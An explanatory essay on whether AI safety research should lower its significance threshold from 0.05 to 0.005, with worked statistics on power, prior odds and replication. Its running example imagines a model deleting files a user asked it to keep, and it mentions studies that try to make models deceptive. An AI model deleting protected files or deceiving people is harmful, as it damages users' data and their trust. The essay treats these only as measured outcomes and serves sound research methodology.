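# Statistical significance thresholds in AI safety research: the case for stricter alpha levels and the arguments against them

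## What a significance threshold decides

A significance threshold, usually written as alpha, is a number that a researcher picks before seeing the data. In many fields it is usually 0.05. If the p-value computed from the data is at or below alpha, the result counts as statistically significant and the researcher rejects the hypothesis under test. *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) proposed lowering the default to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, and the proposal is still in dispute.

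Researchers who study the behaviour of AI systems also use significance tests. They run a language model (a program that responds to written instructions, called prompts, with text or with actions on a computer) many times under two conditions, count how often it does something unsafe, and test whether the counts differ by more than chance would explain. The choice of threshold alone can determine whether they call the difference significant.

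### One experiment, two verdicts

Suppose a team gives a model the same kind of task 500 times under each of two prompts. Under prompt A, the model takes an unsafe action, such as deleting files the user asked it to keep, in 50 runs (10%). Under prompt B, it does so in 75 runs (15%). Prompt B may make unsafe actions more likely, or the difference may be due to chance.

The null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject, and here it is the claim that the two prompts have the same underlying rate of unsafe actions. If they do, the best estimate of that common rate is 125 in 1,000, or 12.5%. The difference between two batches of 500 runs would then scatter around zero with a standard error (its typical size from chance alone) of

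√(0.125 × 0.875 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.0209,

or about 2.1 percentage points. The observed difference is 5 points, so z = 0.05 / 0.0209 = 2.39 standard errors. When the null hypothesis is true, a z of 2.39 or more in either direction turns up about 1.7% of the time. That figure is the p-value: the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The test is two-sided because it counts surprises in both directions.

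With p = 0.017, the team rejects the null hypothesis at an alpha of 0.05 but not at 0.005. A difference of only a few runs would have changed one of these results. With counts of 53 and 72, p would have been 0.07, which is significant at neither level, and with counts of 47 and 78, it would have been 0.003, which is significant at both.

All of this assumes for now that the 1,000 runs are independent, like coin tosses. Repeated samples from the same few scenarios often violate that assumption.

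### The two errors, and power

A false positive occurs when a test rejects a true null hypothesis, so that the team reports a difference between prompts that do not differ. A false negative occurs when the test fails to reject a false null hypothesis. Alpha sets the rate of false positives. If the prompts do not differ, a test at an alpha of 0.05 will still find a significant difference in about one experiment in 20, and a test at 0.005 in about one in 200.

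The rate of false negatives also depends on alpha, as well as on the size of the real difference and the number of runs. Statisticians usually report power instead, which is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a stated size exists. If the true rates are 10% and 15%, an experiment with 500 runs per prompt has a power of about 67% at an alpha of 0.05 and about 34% at 0.005. The stricter threshold therefore cuts false positives tenfold when there is no real difference, but doubles the chance of missing a five-point difference, from about 33% to about 66%. If the true rates were 10% and 20%, the power would be about 99% and 95%, so the stricter threshold would raise the chance of missing the difference only from about 1% to about 5%.

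More runs would raise the power at either threshold. With the number of runs fixed, a lower alpha always means more false negatives.

### What a p-value of 0.017 does not mean

A p-value of 0.017 does not mean that there is a 1.7% chance that the two prompts have the same rate. The American Statistical Association stated in 2016 that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true or the probability that chance alone produced the data (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption. Finding that probability requires knowing how plausible a difference was before the experiment and how well the rival hypothesis accounts for the data.

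The misreading is easy to make. *Higgs in a box* (2022), an account of the discovery of the Higgs boson, warns readers against it but makes the same mistake two paragraphs later, when it describes the physicists' threshold as the chance that only statistical fluctuations caused the signal.

Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, uses a counting example to show that nearly the same p-value can accompany strong evidence for either of two hypotheses. A physicist expects 1 event if the null hypothesis is true and 10 if a rival hypothesis is true, and observes 10. The p-value is about 10^-7, and the data are more than a million times as probable under the rival. If the experiment runs ten times as long, the predictions become 10 and 100. Observing 31 events would then give almost the same p-value as before, but the data would be about a hundred million times as probable under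 the null hypothesis, because 31 is so far short of 100. Such a result would suggest that neither hypothesis is right. Lyons concludes that the threshold ought to fall as the amount of data grows, but sees no obvious way to put this into practice.

A p-value does not measure the size of an effect either. Rates of 10% and 10.5%, with 42,000 runs per prompt, would also give p = 0.017. Rates of 10% and 15%, with only 40 runs per prompt (4 unsafe runs against 6), give p = 0.50. This result does not show that the prompts are equally safe, because 40 runs per prompt were very unlikely to detect a difference of this size. For reasons like these, the Association's statement advises against basing a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

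### Fisher's evidence and Neyman and Pearson's error rates

Current practice combines two traditions that disagreed about the purpose of a test. Ronald Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, where experiments usually tested whether a new treatment raised crop yields. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), he used the 5% level as a screen. He ignored results that fell short of it, but a single result that reached it was not enough. He considered a fact established only if "a properly designed experiment rarely fails to give this level of significance." The essay *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) explains why such a lenient screen made sense to him. If someone wrongly reported an improvement in yields, others would try the treatment, fail to reproduce the improvement and drop it, which did less harm than overlooking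 a useful innovation.

Fisher chose 5% for convenience and did not want it applied mechanically. *Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018) argues against any universal threshold by quoting a later remark of his, "No scientific worker has a fixed level of significance." In Fisher's tradition, the p-value is a graded measure of evidence against the null hypothesis. A p-value of 0.017 is somewhat stronger evidence than 0.04, and much weaker than 0.0001.

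Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson treated a test as a rule for making decisions. The researcher fixes alpha in advance, either rejects the null hypothesis or does not, and accepts that over many tests of true null hypotheses the rule will wrongly reject a proportion alpha of them. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) accordingly describes the choice of alpha as an explicit trade-off between false positives and false negatives, with weights that depend on the problem. On Neyman and Pearson's view, the decision depends only on whether the p-value falls below alpha. At a threshold of 0.05, the team with the two prompts would have made the same decision with p = 0.049 as it did with p = 0.017.

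Most papers now announce a threshold in the style of Neyman and Pearson, then report an exact p-value and discuss its strength in the style of Fisher. Mixing the two approaches is often harmless, but it confuses the debate over lowering the threshold to 0.005. Benjamin and colleagues object to 0.05 partly because a p-value near it is weak evidence. Lakens and colleagues agree that the evidence is weak but question whether error rates should be based on strength of evidence.

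### Why genomics and particle physics are stricter

Two fields gave up 0.05 for their main discoveries long ago, and both come up whenever someone proposes a stricter threshold elsewhere.

Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of large numbers of people at hundreds of thousands or millions of positions to find variants associated with a disease or trait. At an alpha of 0.05, a million tests of variants with no effect would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), which gives a threshold of 5 × 10^-8 for a million tests. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, trace this threshold to a calculation that assumed 100,000 genes with five variants tested in each. Those assumptions are obsolete, but two later estimates were close to the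 same threshold. One, based on correlations between neighbouring variants, was 5.5 × 10^-8, and Dudbridge and Gusnanto's own, based on British genotype data, was 7.2 × 10^-8.

In *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021) credit the threshold with producing robust findings in a field that had reported many results nobody could repeat. They also found that it misses real signals. When they relaxed it to 5 × 10^-7 in simulated studies, most of the additional findings were real, with 18% false in studies of about 20,000 people and 8% false in studies of more than 120,000.

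Lakens and colleagues point out that the tiny genome-wide threshold only corrects for the number of tests, and that the risk of a false positive across the whole study is still 5%. This limits how far the threshold supports a lower alpha in general. A study that runs fewer tests needs less correction. *Increased frequency of rare damaging variants in PLIN4*, a study of anorexia nervosa, reports a p-value of about 10^-5, which fails the genome-wide threshold. But its analysis covered only 32 candidate genes, and multiplying by 32 gives about 0.0003, well below 0.05. Dudbridge and Gusnanto give another reason for strictness, which applies even to a single test. If someone picked one variant at random and obtained p = 0.05, no correction would apply, but announcing a discovery would be absurd because there was almost no reason to expect an association beforehand.

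The convention in particle physics is five sigma, meaning an excess of events at least five standard errors above what known processes would produce. The corresponding one-sided p-value is 2.87 × 10^-7, or about 1 in 3.5 million. Grosso and colleagues trace the rule to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, when researchers searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms. Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced 100,000 or more potential bumps a year. Chance produces a four-sigma bump about once in 32,000 tries, so physicists could expect several every year with no particle behind them. A five-sigma bump would appear by chance about once in 35 years. In his Nobel lecture, Luis Alvarez described a computer program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones. The first experimenter to try it picked out two of the simulated histograms as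 significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

Besides the number of places to look, Lyons lists three traditional arguments for five sigma: many past effects of three or four sigma disappeared with more data, some claims are very improbable to begin with, and physicists may underestimate their systematic errors, which are faults in the apparatus or analysis that more data will not average out. If those errors dominate and are twice as large as estimated, a five-sigma result drops to 2.5 sigma, and its p-value becomes about 20,000 times larger.

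Lyons nonetheless regards a uniform five sigma as far too blunt, because all these considerations vary between searches. He suggests three sigma for the production of single top quarks, which established theory had already predicted, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. Physicists already require only 95% confidence to claim that a particle does not exist within some range of masses because, as Grosso and colleagues explain, someone will find a wrongly excluded particle later, whereas a false discovery can send a whole field in the wrong direction.

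### What studies of model behaviour test

Studies of AI models rarely report a million comparisons. A typical hypothesis concerns how often a behaviour occurs under two conditions, such as two models, two prompts, or one model before and after a round of training. The behaviour may be sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), refusal of a request, or deception. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a growing body of work that puts models through economic games, moral dilemmas and social scenarios, as psychologists do with people, to study the models' reasoning, biases and alignment with human intentions.

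A confirmatory study tests a hypothesis that the researchers fixed before they had the data, and the error rates described above apply to this kind of study. In an exploratory study, researchers look through data for hypotheses to test later. Both are legitimate, but a p-value from an exploratory search does not have its usual meaning. To let readers tell the two apart, researchers can preregister a study, which means filing a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting any data.

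The distinction matters more when data are quick and inexpensive to collect. Vaccaro notes that running one more configuration of an experiment on a model takes seconds and costs pennies, while recruiting human participants is slow and expensive enough to discourage endless retries. Suppose the team in the example had tried twenty variants of prompt B, none of which made any difference, each in a fresh comparison with prompt A. The chance that at least one comparison would reach p = 0.017 or lower is about 29%. If the team published only that comparison, its paper would look exactly like one from a team that had planned a single comparison and run it once.

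## The argument for moving from 0.05 to 0.005

Under the proposal by Benjamin and colleagues, the team whose two prompts gave p = 0.017 could still publish its result but would have to call it "suggestive" instead of "statistically significant". The 72 authors believe the 0.05 threshold is a leading cause of findings that fail to replicate. They argue that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence, and that the threshold admits too many false positives in fields where most tested ideas are wrong. They also cite replication projects in which findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated about twice as often as weaker ones.

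### What the proposal covers

The recommendation applies to significance tests used to claim new effects in fields where 0.05 is the default threshold. Benjamin and colleagues set no threshold for replications, such as a second team rerunning the two prompts to check the first team's claim.

"Redefine Statistical Significance" says that journals should not reject a paper because its p-value falls between 0.005 and 0.05. It also treats 0.005 as a standard for evidence, not for policy action. A company that found p = 0.017 for a rise in unsafe actions could therefore drop prompt B from its product the same day without claiming a discovery.

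Many of the 72 would rather replace significance tests. They proposed a lower threshold because researchers already know how to use one and so might accept the change quickly. They agree that the best threshold depends on how plausible the hypothesis is, how many tests are run and how serious each type of error would be, and that no threshold makes up for poor design or selective reporting. They still want a common default so that readers within a field have a consistent benchmark.

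Psychologists had barely responded to the 0.005 proposal by 2021. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, which extracted alpha levels from published articles, found that levels other than 0.05 were extremely rare and that their use did not change notably over the period. Most of the articles that mentioned 0.005 were brain-imaging studies that had corrected 0.05 for many tests.

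Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, one of the 72, sorts the wider debate into three camps in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XVI*, a blog post. One camp would lower the default, another (which includes Lakens and colleagues) would have researchers justify an alpha for each study, and a third would stop using p-values to declare success at all. The fullest defence of the lower default against the second camp is J. P. de Ruiter's *Redefine or Justify?*

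### How strongly a p-value can favour an effect

The prior odds are the odds, before the data, that the tested effect exists. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it does not. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds after the data = Bayes factor × prior odds.

If the prior odds that an effect is real are 1:10 and the Bayes factor in its favor is 5, the odds after seeing the data are 5:10, a probability of one in three.

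The Bayes factor depends on what the rival hypothesis predicts, so a p-value alone does not determine it. But for a given p-value, researchers can calculate the largest possible Bayes factor across a broad class of rival hypotheses.

When the null hypothesis is true, all p-values are equally likely. A value between 0.04 and 0.05 turns up as often as one between 0.84 and 0.85. When an effect exists, small p-values become more common and large ones rarer. A simple way to describe this is to suppose that p-values then follow the density

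ξ p^(ξ − 1), with ξ between 0 and 1.

Setting ξ to 1 gives the flat density of the null hypothesis, and lower values of ξ concentrate the p-values more heavily near zero. Because the flat density equals 1 everywhere, the Bayes factor for an observed p-value is ξ p^(ξ − 1).

The next step is to choose the ξ that makes this number as large as possible. A steeper pile helps only up to a point. If ξ is very small, the rival hypothesis predicts p-values much closer to zero than the observed one, and fits the observed one badly. Calculus puts the best choice at ξ = −1/ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm, and substituting it gives

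largest Bayes factor = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), with e ≈ 2.718.

For p = 0.05, ln p is −3.00, so the denominator is 2.718 × 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.407 and the bound is about 2.5. Benjamin and colleagues give this formula as a large-sample bound that holds, under some technical conditions, whenever effects near zero are the most probable under the rival hypothesis and larger effects are progressively less probable.

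| p-value | Largest Bayes factor | Highest probability of an effect at prior odds of 1:10 | Highest probability at prior odds of 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 20% | 71% |
| 0.017 | 5.4 | 35% | 84% |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | 58% | 93% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 84% | 98% |

(The second row uses the example's unrounded p-value, 0.0168.) If the team had put the odds that its prompts differ at 1:10 before the experiment, it should still think afterwards that they probably do not differ.

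Benjamin and colleagues repeated the conversion with other alternative hypotheses, such as an effect that a study would have 75% power to detect. The Bayes factors ranged from about 2.5 to 3.4 at p = 0.05 and from about 14 to 26 at p = 0.005. On conventional scales, the lower range counts as "weak" or "very weak" evidence and the higher one as "substantial" to "strong". If the prior odds of a real effect are 1:10, even a Bayes factor of 3.4 leaves odds of about 3:1 in favour of the null hypothesis.

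### How far these figures depend on their assumptions

Lakens and colleagues object that the figures hold only for two-sided tests of a point null, the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero. One-sided tests, or null hypotheses that cover a range, would imply other thresholds. Lakens and colleagues also see no reason why a p-value threshold should match equally arbitrary labels for Bayes factors.

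The strength of the evidence from the two prompts depends on the rival hypothesis. If the rival hypothesis was that prompt B adds exactly the 5 points observed, the data are about 17 times as probable under it as under the null hypothesis. If it was that prompt B adds exactly 10 points, the observed difference lies halfway between the predictions of 0 and 10, and the Bayes factor is about 1. The p-value is 0.017 in both cases. A team that had predicted a rise of about 5 points from an earlier pilot study could reasonably claim a Bayes factor near 17, which would turn prior odds of 1:10 into a probability of about 64%. The 35% ceiling applies to a team without such a specific prediction.

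The objection is a much weaker defense of p = 0.05. Even if someone chooses the rival hypothesis after seeing the data, so that it predicts the exact size and direction of the observed effect, the Bayes factor is only 6.8. No other hypothesis about the size of the effect can produce a higher one. With prior odds of 1:10, the probability that the effect is real would be about 41%. De Ruiter therefore seems right that disputes about the conversion affect how far to lower alpha, but don't change the fact that 0.05 is weak evidence. He adds that nearly all published tests are two-sided tests of a point null.

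At ordinary sample sizes, the concern about false positives still largely applies to studies of language models, even though the point null hypothesis that two prompts produce exactly equal rates is nearly always false. A model's output probabilities depend on every word of the prompt, so two different prompts almost certainly differ in some distant decimal place, and strictly speaking there are hardly any false positives. But if the true rates were 10% and 10.1%, an experiment with 500 runs per prompt would reach p = 0.05 about 5% of the time, just as it would if the rates were equal. Detecting the difference reliably would take well over a million runs per prompt.

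*How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence* criticises Benjamin and colleagues for ignoring very large studies. It argues that a fixed alpha of 0.05 will often give spurious significance once a study has more than about 10,000 observations. On that view, the appropriate alpha falls as the sample grows, so neither 0.05 nor 0.005 suits every study. Lyons reached a similar view in physics.

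De Ruiter also responds to Lakens and colleagues, who question whether error rates should be based on strength of evidence. He argues that a published study would be of little use if it reported only how often such tests go wrong in the long run, because readers want to know what this experiment showed. They do, but a team can tell them by reporting a Bayes factor, whatever its alpha. The weakness of evidence at 0.05 is a good reason to distrust a lone result with p = 0.04, but showing that a whole field should change its threshold requires a further argument about how many such results are false.

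### What share of significant findings is false

If researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are right and 1,000 are wrong, the prior odds are 1:10. Tests with 80% power detect 80 of the 100 real effects. At an alpha of 0.05, they also produce 50 false positives from the 1,000 wrong hypotheses, so 50 of the 130 significant findings, or 38%, are false. At an alpha of 0.005, there would be 5 false positives. If the researchers also enlarged their samples enough to keep 80% power, 5 of their 85 significant findings, or 6%, would be false.

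In general, if φ is the proportion of tested null hypotheses that are true and 1 − β is the power,

false positive share = αφ / (αφ + (1 − β)(1 − φ)).

The numerator counts the true null hypotheses that the tests reject, and the denominator counts all rejections. Benjamin and colleagues call this ratio the false positive rate, but it differs from alpha, which is the proportion of true null hypotheses that the tests reject.

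| Prior odds of an effect | False positive share at alpha 0.05 | False positive share at alpha 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1:40 | 71% | 20% |
| 1:10 | 38% | 6% |
| 1:5 | 24% | 3% |
| 1:1 | 6% | 0.6% |

(Power is 80% throughout.)

When the prior odds of a real effect are low, greater power cannot reduce the false positive share enough at a threshold of 0.05. With prior odds of 1:10, 33% of significant results would be false positives even if the tests never missed a real effect, compared with 5% at a threshold of 0.005. Lower power raises the share further. In a field full of experiments like the one with 500 runs per prompt (67% power at 0.05 and 34% at 0.005), the same odds would give a false positive share of 43% at 0.05 and 13% at 0.005.

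These percentages are averages over all significant findings, and the many findings with p-values far below the threshold pull them down. For a finding with p just under 0.005, the earlier bound and the same prior odds give the null hypothesis a probability of at least 42%, much higher than the 6% average. A field that adopts 0.005 therefore can't treat each of its significant findings as about 94% certain.

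The calculation depends heavily on the prior odds. Benjamin and colleagues put these at 1:10 for psychology experiments, based on analyses of replication results and on prediction markets in which researchers bet on whether findings will replicate. They cite a similar figure for cancer clinical trials and expect a much lower one for preclinical biomedical research. Lakens and colleagues trace the psychology figure to a model of publication bias applied to only 73 studies. They also argue that prior odds have little meaning unless researchers specify whether they cover all hypotheses in science, those in one discipline or those of a single researcher, and that there are too few representative data to estimate them.

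De Ruiter answers that any such calculation needs assumed odds, that 1:10 is a reasonable approximation, and that the exact value matters only for how far to lower alpha. But the odds also affect whether to lower it at all. With even odds, the false positive share at 0.05 is about 6%, close to the level that Benjamin and colleagues consider reasonable for a threshold of 0.005 at odds of 1:10. In a field that mostly tests hypotheses with even odds, the false positive share would therefore give little reason to change the threshold.

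### Prior odds in studies of model behaviour

There appears to be no published estimate of the prior odds for hypotheses about model behaviour, nor of a replication rate for the field as a whole. Choosing a reference class is also difficult, because studies of model behaviour test very different hypotheses. A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then tests whether it refuses them more often expects to find a difference. The prior odds may be better than even, and an alpha of 0.05 would then produce few false findings. A researcher who tries two hundred small changes of wording in the hope that one of them makes a model deceptive may face odds of 1:40 or worse, and most of the significant results at the same alpha would then be false.

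Repeating an experiment on a model can also mean running the same prompts again on that model, which tests whether the first result was due to chance, or running them on a newer model, which tests whether the finding carries over. A finding may fail to carry over even if the original result was correct. In *Redefine statistical significance*, replication means repeating a study with new people, which partly tests for chance and partly tests whether the finding carries over.

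A few recent papers include replications, but too few to estimate a replication rate. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reran a study of how prompting techniques affect the code that models produce, and judged the results broadly consistent with the original. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared autobiographical scenes that a model wrote in 2025 with records of the life they described. It then gave similar inputs to two models from 2026. With both models, the scenes failed verification on all 60 sampled days, which matched the earlier result. The rerun compared models from different companies and used different raters, so it cannot show whether newer models in general confabulate as much as older ones.

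*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which examines whether a language model gives the same answer twice when asked to identify the structure of a prompt, is less encouraging. The study audited seven of its own claims and assumptions, and only one remained strongly supported. The other six failed under checks that required no new data, such as running sensitivity comparisons whose results the study had asserted without testing. A lower alpha would not have prevented such failures. The study also found that ten of the fifteen models it named were no longer available by August 2026. Companies withdraw models so quickly that exact replication may soon become impossible, so a field-wide replication rate like those in psychology will be hard to obtain.

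### Whether findings with lower p-values replicate more often

Benjamin and colleagues looked at two projects that repeated published experiments, one in psychology and one in experimental economics. They counted a replication as successful if it reached p < 0.05 in the same direction as the original. In psychology, 50% of findings with original p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%.

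The psychology comparison uses only 93 studies and the economics comparison only 16. With so few studies, the economics percentages must come from about six successes in seven against four in nine, and a test of those counts gives a p-value of roughly 0.15. For psychology, Lakens and colleagues count 23 successes in 47 against 11 in 45. Their test of the difference gives p = 0.015 and a Bayes factor of 6.84, so the evidence for the proposal is only suggestive by the proposal's own standard. They add that a success rate of about half, even below 0.005, needs explaining before that threshold is adopted across the sciences.

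De Ruiter finds it odd that critics who want to abolish the label "significant" rely on it here. He also points out that each data point in this comparison is an entire study, so evidence meeting a stricter standard would be extremely hard to collect.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four replication projects. About 74% of the findings with original p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. The difference has a p-value below 0.001 and was in the same direction in all four projects. Over half of the findings came from the psychology and economics projects that Benjamin and colleagues had already used, so this is only partly new evidence. When Gordon and colleagues analysed each project separately and combined the four estimates, the p-value was 0.019, which counts as suggestive under the 0.005 convention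 they adopt.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They repeated 26 online experiments with samples averaging 3.5 times the original size, and 14 replicated. Experiments with lower original p-values tended to replicate more often (correlation −0.40, p = 0.043), though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. They had also used a betting market to select mostly the experiments that traders thought most or least likely to replicate, which may have strengthened the correlation.

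In the largest recent replication project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. They succeeded with 55% of the claims and, after weighting for papers with several claims, 49% of the papers. They report these rates by discipline and type of data, but leave the question of what predicts success to other work.

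### What the replication gap can show

Together, the projects leave little doubt that findings with lower p-values replicate more often. It is harder to tell how much of that difference in replication rates would carry over into more reliable research under a lower threshold.

One possible cause of the gap is p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until the p-value falls below the threshold. Lakens and colleagues argue that it probably explains some of the poor record of p-values just under 0.05, because people who p-hack tend to stop there. If so, researchers might keep going until they got below 0.005, and findings just under the new threshold would have the same problem.

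De Ruiter argues that this supports the proposal, because getting below 0.005 takes more work and more conspicuous liberties with the data, so researchers are more likely to notice what they are doing and reviewers are more likely to object. Simulations partly support him. *Big little lies*, a compendium of p-hacking strategies, reports that the highest false positive rates fell substantially when the threshold moved from 0.05 to 0.005. In the earlier example of twenty useless variants of prompt B, the chance that at least one reaches significance falls from 64% at 0.05 to 10% at 0.005. This reduction is large, but smaller than the tenfold reduction for a single honest test.

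De Ruiter's argument about effort is weaker when the subject is a language model, because each new attempt takes so little work. By chance alone, it takes 20 attempts on average to reach p = 0.05 and 200 to reach p = 0.005, and a script can run 200 variants of a prompt overnight. A lower threshold still increases the effort needed to produce a false discovery, but that effort may remain manageable unless something else, such as a plan fixed in advance, limits the number of attempts.

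De Ruiter also argues that the case for a lower alpha needs no replication data. For a given design and sample size, a smaller p-value goes with a larger observed effect, and larger effects are easier to replicate. The argument is sound, but it would apply equally to a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001. It also means that results with smaller p-values would replicate more often even if every original finding were true. Suppose two studies each measured a real effect exactly, one with p = 0.05 and the other with p = 0.005. Identical repetitions would reach p < 0.05 about 50% of the time for the first and 80% for the second. Replication projects usually use larger samples, which narrows this difference. But published effects tend to be exaggerated, so even a larger sample can fail to detect a real effect. Gordon and colleagues warn that some of the failures in the psychology and economics projects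 may be false negatives for this reason.

Failed replications therefore do not directly measure the share of false positives. Replication Index's *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences*, a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, tries to separate the two. From the spread of test statistics in 222 significant original results from the 2015 psychology project and the project of Tyner and colleagues, it estimates that 48% of all studies, published or not, would have reached significance. Even in the worst case, in which every real effect led to a significant result, about 55 of every 100 tests would have had a true null hypothesis. At an alpha of 0.05, those 55 would produce about 3 false positives among the 48 significant results, or 6%.

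The estimated ceiling on the false positive share at 0.05 is 6%, far below the 38% that follows from prior odds of 1:10 and 80% power. The uncertainty is wide, but even the upper end of the range, 26%, is below 38%. On this account, most failed replications concern real effects that turned out smaller in the new study. Replication Index nonetheless presents the result as support for a threshold of 0.005, because the stricter threshold lowers the estimated ceiling from 6% to 2%. A more sceptical reading is that if only about 6% of significant findings are false at 0.05, a stricter threshold brings a modest gain, and the exaggeration of real effects deserves more attention.

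Finally, a finding can replicate and still be wrong. *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence* argues that replicability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy evidence, and Tyner and colleagues caution that an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure. This can easily happen in automated tests of AI models. Suppose the script that counts unsafe actions in the two-prompt experiment records moved files as deleted, and prompt B leads the model to move files more often. Every team that reused the script would also find more unsafe actions under prompt B, and with enough runs the difference would pass any threshold.

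## Choosing a threshold by what each error costs

Suppose prompt B raises the rate of unsafe actions from 10% to 15%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The team needs about 683 runs under each prompt at an alpha of 0.05 and about 1,158 at 0.005, an increase of 70%. The number of runs is proportional to the square of the sum of two z-values. The first is the cut-off for significance, which is 1.96 standard errors at 0.05 and 2.81 at 0.005. The second is 0.84, the margin by which the expected result must exceed the cut-off to give 80% power. The squared sums are 7.85 and 13.3. Their ratio doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so the 70% increase applies to large and small effects alike, as long as the samples are not tiny. Lakens and colleagues put the increase at 88% for one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction.

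If the team can do only 683 runs per prompt and adopts 0.005 anyway, its power to detect a true difference of 5 points drops from 80% to about 50%, because the expected result of 2.80 standard errors is almost exactly at the cut-off.

Bartoš and Maier (2022), in *Power or Alpha?*, argue that this loss of power is worth accepting. They compared raising power with lowering alpha as ways to reduce the false positive share, and found that lowering alpha works better in almost all realistic conditions, even if the sample cannot grow. The two-prompt example fits their argument, since with 683 runs per prompt and prior odds of 1:10, lowering alpha to 0.005 cuts the false positive share from 38% to 9% despite the lower power. But that share leaves out the real effects that a study misses, and in this example the team would miss 50 of every 100 instead of 20. A researcher who cared only about the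 false positive share would keep lowering alpha until nothing was significant, so any sensible stopping point depends on how much a missed effect matters.

### Three harms that critics expect

Lakens and colleagues expect a lower default threshold to do harm in three ways. First, larger original studies would leave less money, time and participants for replications, which are already rare. A budget of 2,732 runs is enough for the two-prompt experiment and a full replication if both use 0.05. At 0.005, the original experiment alone takes 2,316 runs, leaving 416 for the replication.

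Statistically, one large study is still better than an original study plus a replication. If the team requires both to reach 0.05 in the same direction, the pair has a false positive rate of 1 in 800 and a power of 64%. A single study that used all 2,732 runs and had the same false positive rate would have a power of about 77%. The replication therefore needs a justification other than sample size, such as the chance that a second team writes its own scoring script and finds a fault in the first one.

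Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, add that a stricter threshold can even lower the replication rate. In their example, 30% of the tested effects exist, each effect is half a standard deviation, and every study has 60 participants per group. A significant finding has a 76% chance of replicating at an alpha of 0.05 but only 54% at 0.005. The chance drops because they require the replication to reach 0.005 as well. Benjamin and colleagues did not propose that requirement, and if the replication has to reach only 0.05, the chance rises to about 84%.

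The second harm is a loss of breadth. When every study needs more participants, researchers may turn to people who are easy to recruit, such as undergraduates, and avoid studying patients with rare conditions or following people for years. Daniel Benjamin, the first author of the 0.005 proposal, accepts this kind of trade-off in *Questions and Answers* (Benjamin, Esarey and colleagues, 2017), a written follow-up to a panel discussion. He says that researchers have given too little weight to sample size, and that giving it more will mean sacrificing some other qualities of good research.

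The third is that a new threshold would focus even more attention on single p-values, and would exaggerate published effects if journals kept favouring significant results. If the true difference between the two prompts is 5 points and each is run 683 times, the average observed difference is 5.6 points among experiments that reach 0.05 and 6.4 among those that reach 0.005, because the stricter threshold requires a larger observed difference. If the team raises its sample to 1,158 runs per prompt to keep its power at 80%, the average at 0.005 is 5.5.

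Those figures apply when the effect exists. In *Lowering the threshold of statistical significance to p < 0.005* (2017, corrigendum 2018), Esarey also considered a mixture in which half of the tested relationships were zero. In that mixture, a stricter threshold reduced the average exaggeration, because every false positive overstates an effect of zero and the stricter threshold removes most of them. The objection is therefore strong in a field where most tested effects are real and samples cannot be enlarged, and much weaker in a field where many hypotheses are wrong. On the concern about attention to single p-values, Benjamin says he would stop advocating 0.005 if it undermined more important reforms, but he sees it as an addition to them.

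### Cheap runs and scarce units

Most of these harms come from the cost of a larger sample, which is trivial for many experiments on models. At five cents a run, the 950 extra runs that the two-prompt experiment needs at a threshold of 0.005 cost $47.50. By paying for them, the team keeps its statistical power, avoids the extra exaggeration and has almost as much money left for a replication as before. But if each run is an agent working for hours at a cost of $20, the same 950 runs cost $19,000.

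The worry about breadth still applies to AI research, but in a different form. Just as psychologists can conveniently sample a lecture hall of students, AI researchers can use a scenario that a script can score and a model that costs little to query. Another thousand runs of that scenario make its estimate more precise, but they don't show whether the behaviour turns up anywhere else. A team that has to reach 0.005 may prefer those runs to the harder work of writing new scenarios.

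The original objection applies fully when trained models are the scarce unit. Suppose a team wants to test whether training method B produces models that behave unsafely more often than method A does. Ten thousand runs of one model from each method would show only how those two models behave, so the team has to train several with each. Say the average rates under the two methods differ by twice the standard deviation among models trained in the same way, which is a very large effect. With five models per method, a t-test has 79% power at a threshold of 0.05 and 35% at 0.005. Restoring power to about 80% at the stricter threshold takes nine models per method. The team needs 80% more models because strict thresholds are especially hard to reach when the variation must be estimated from only a few.

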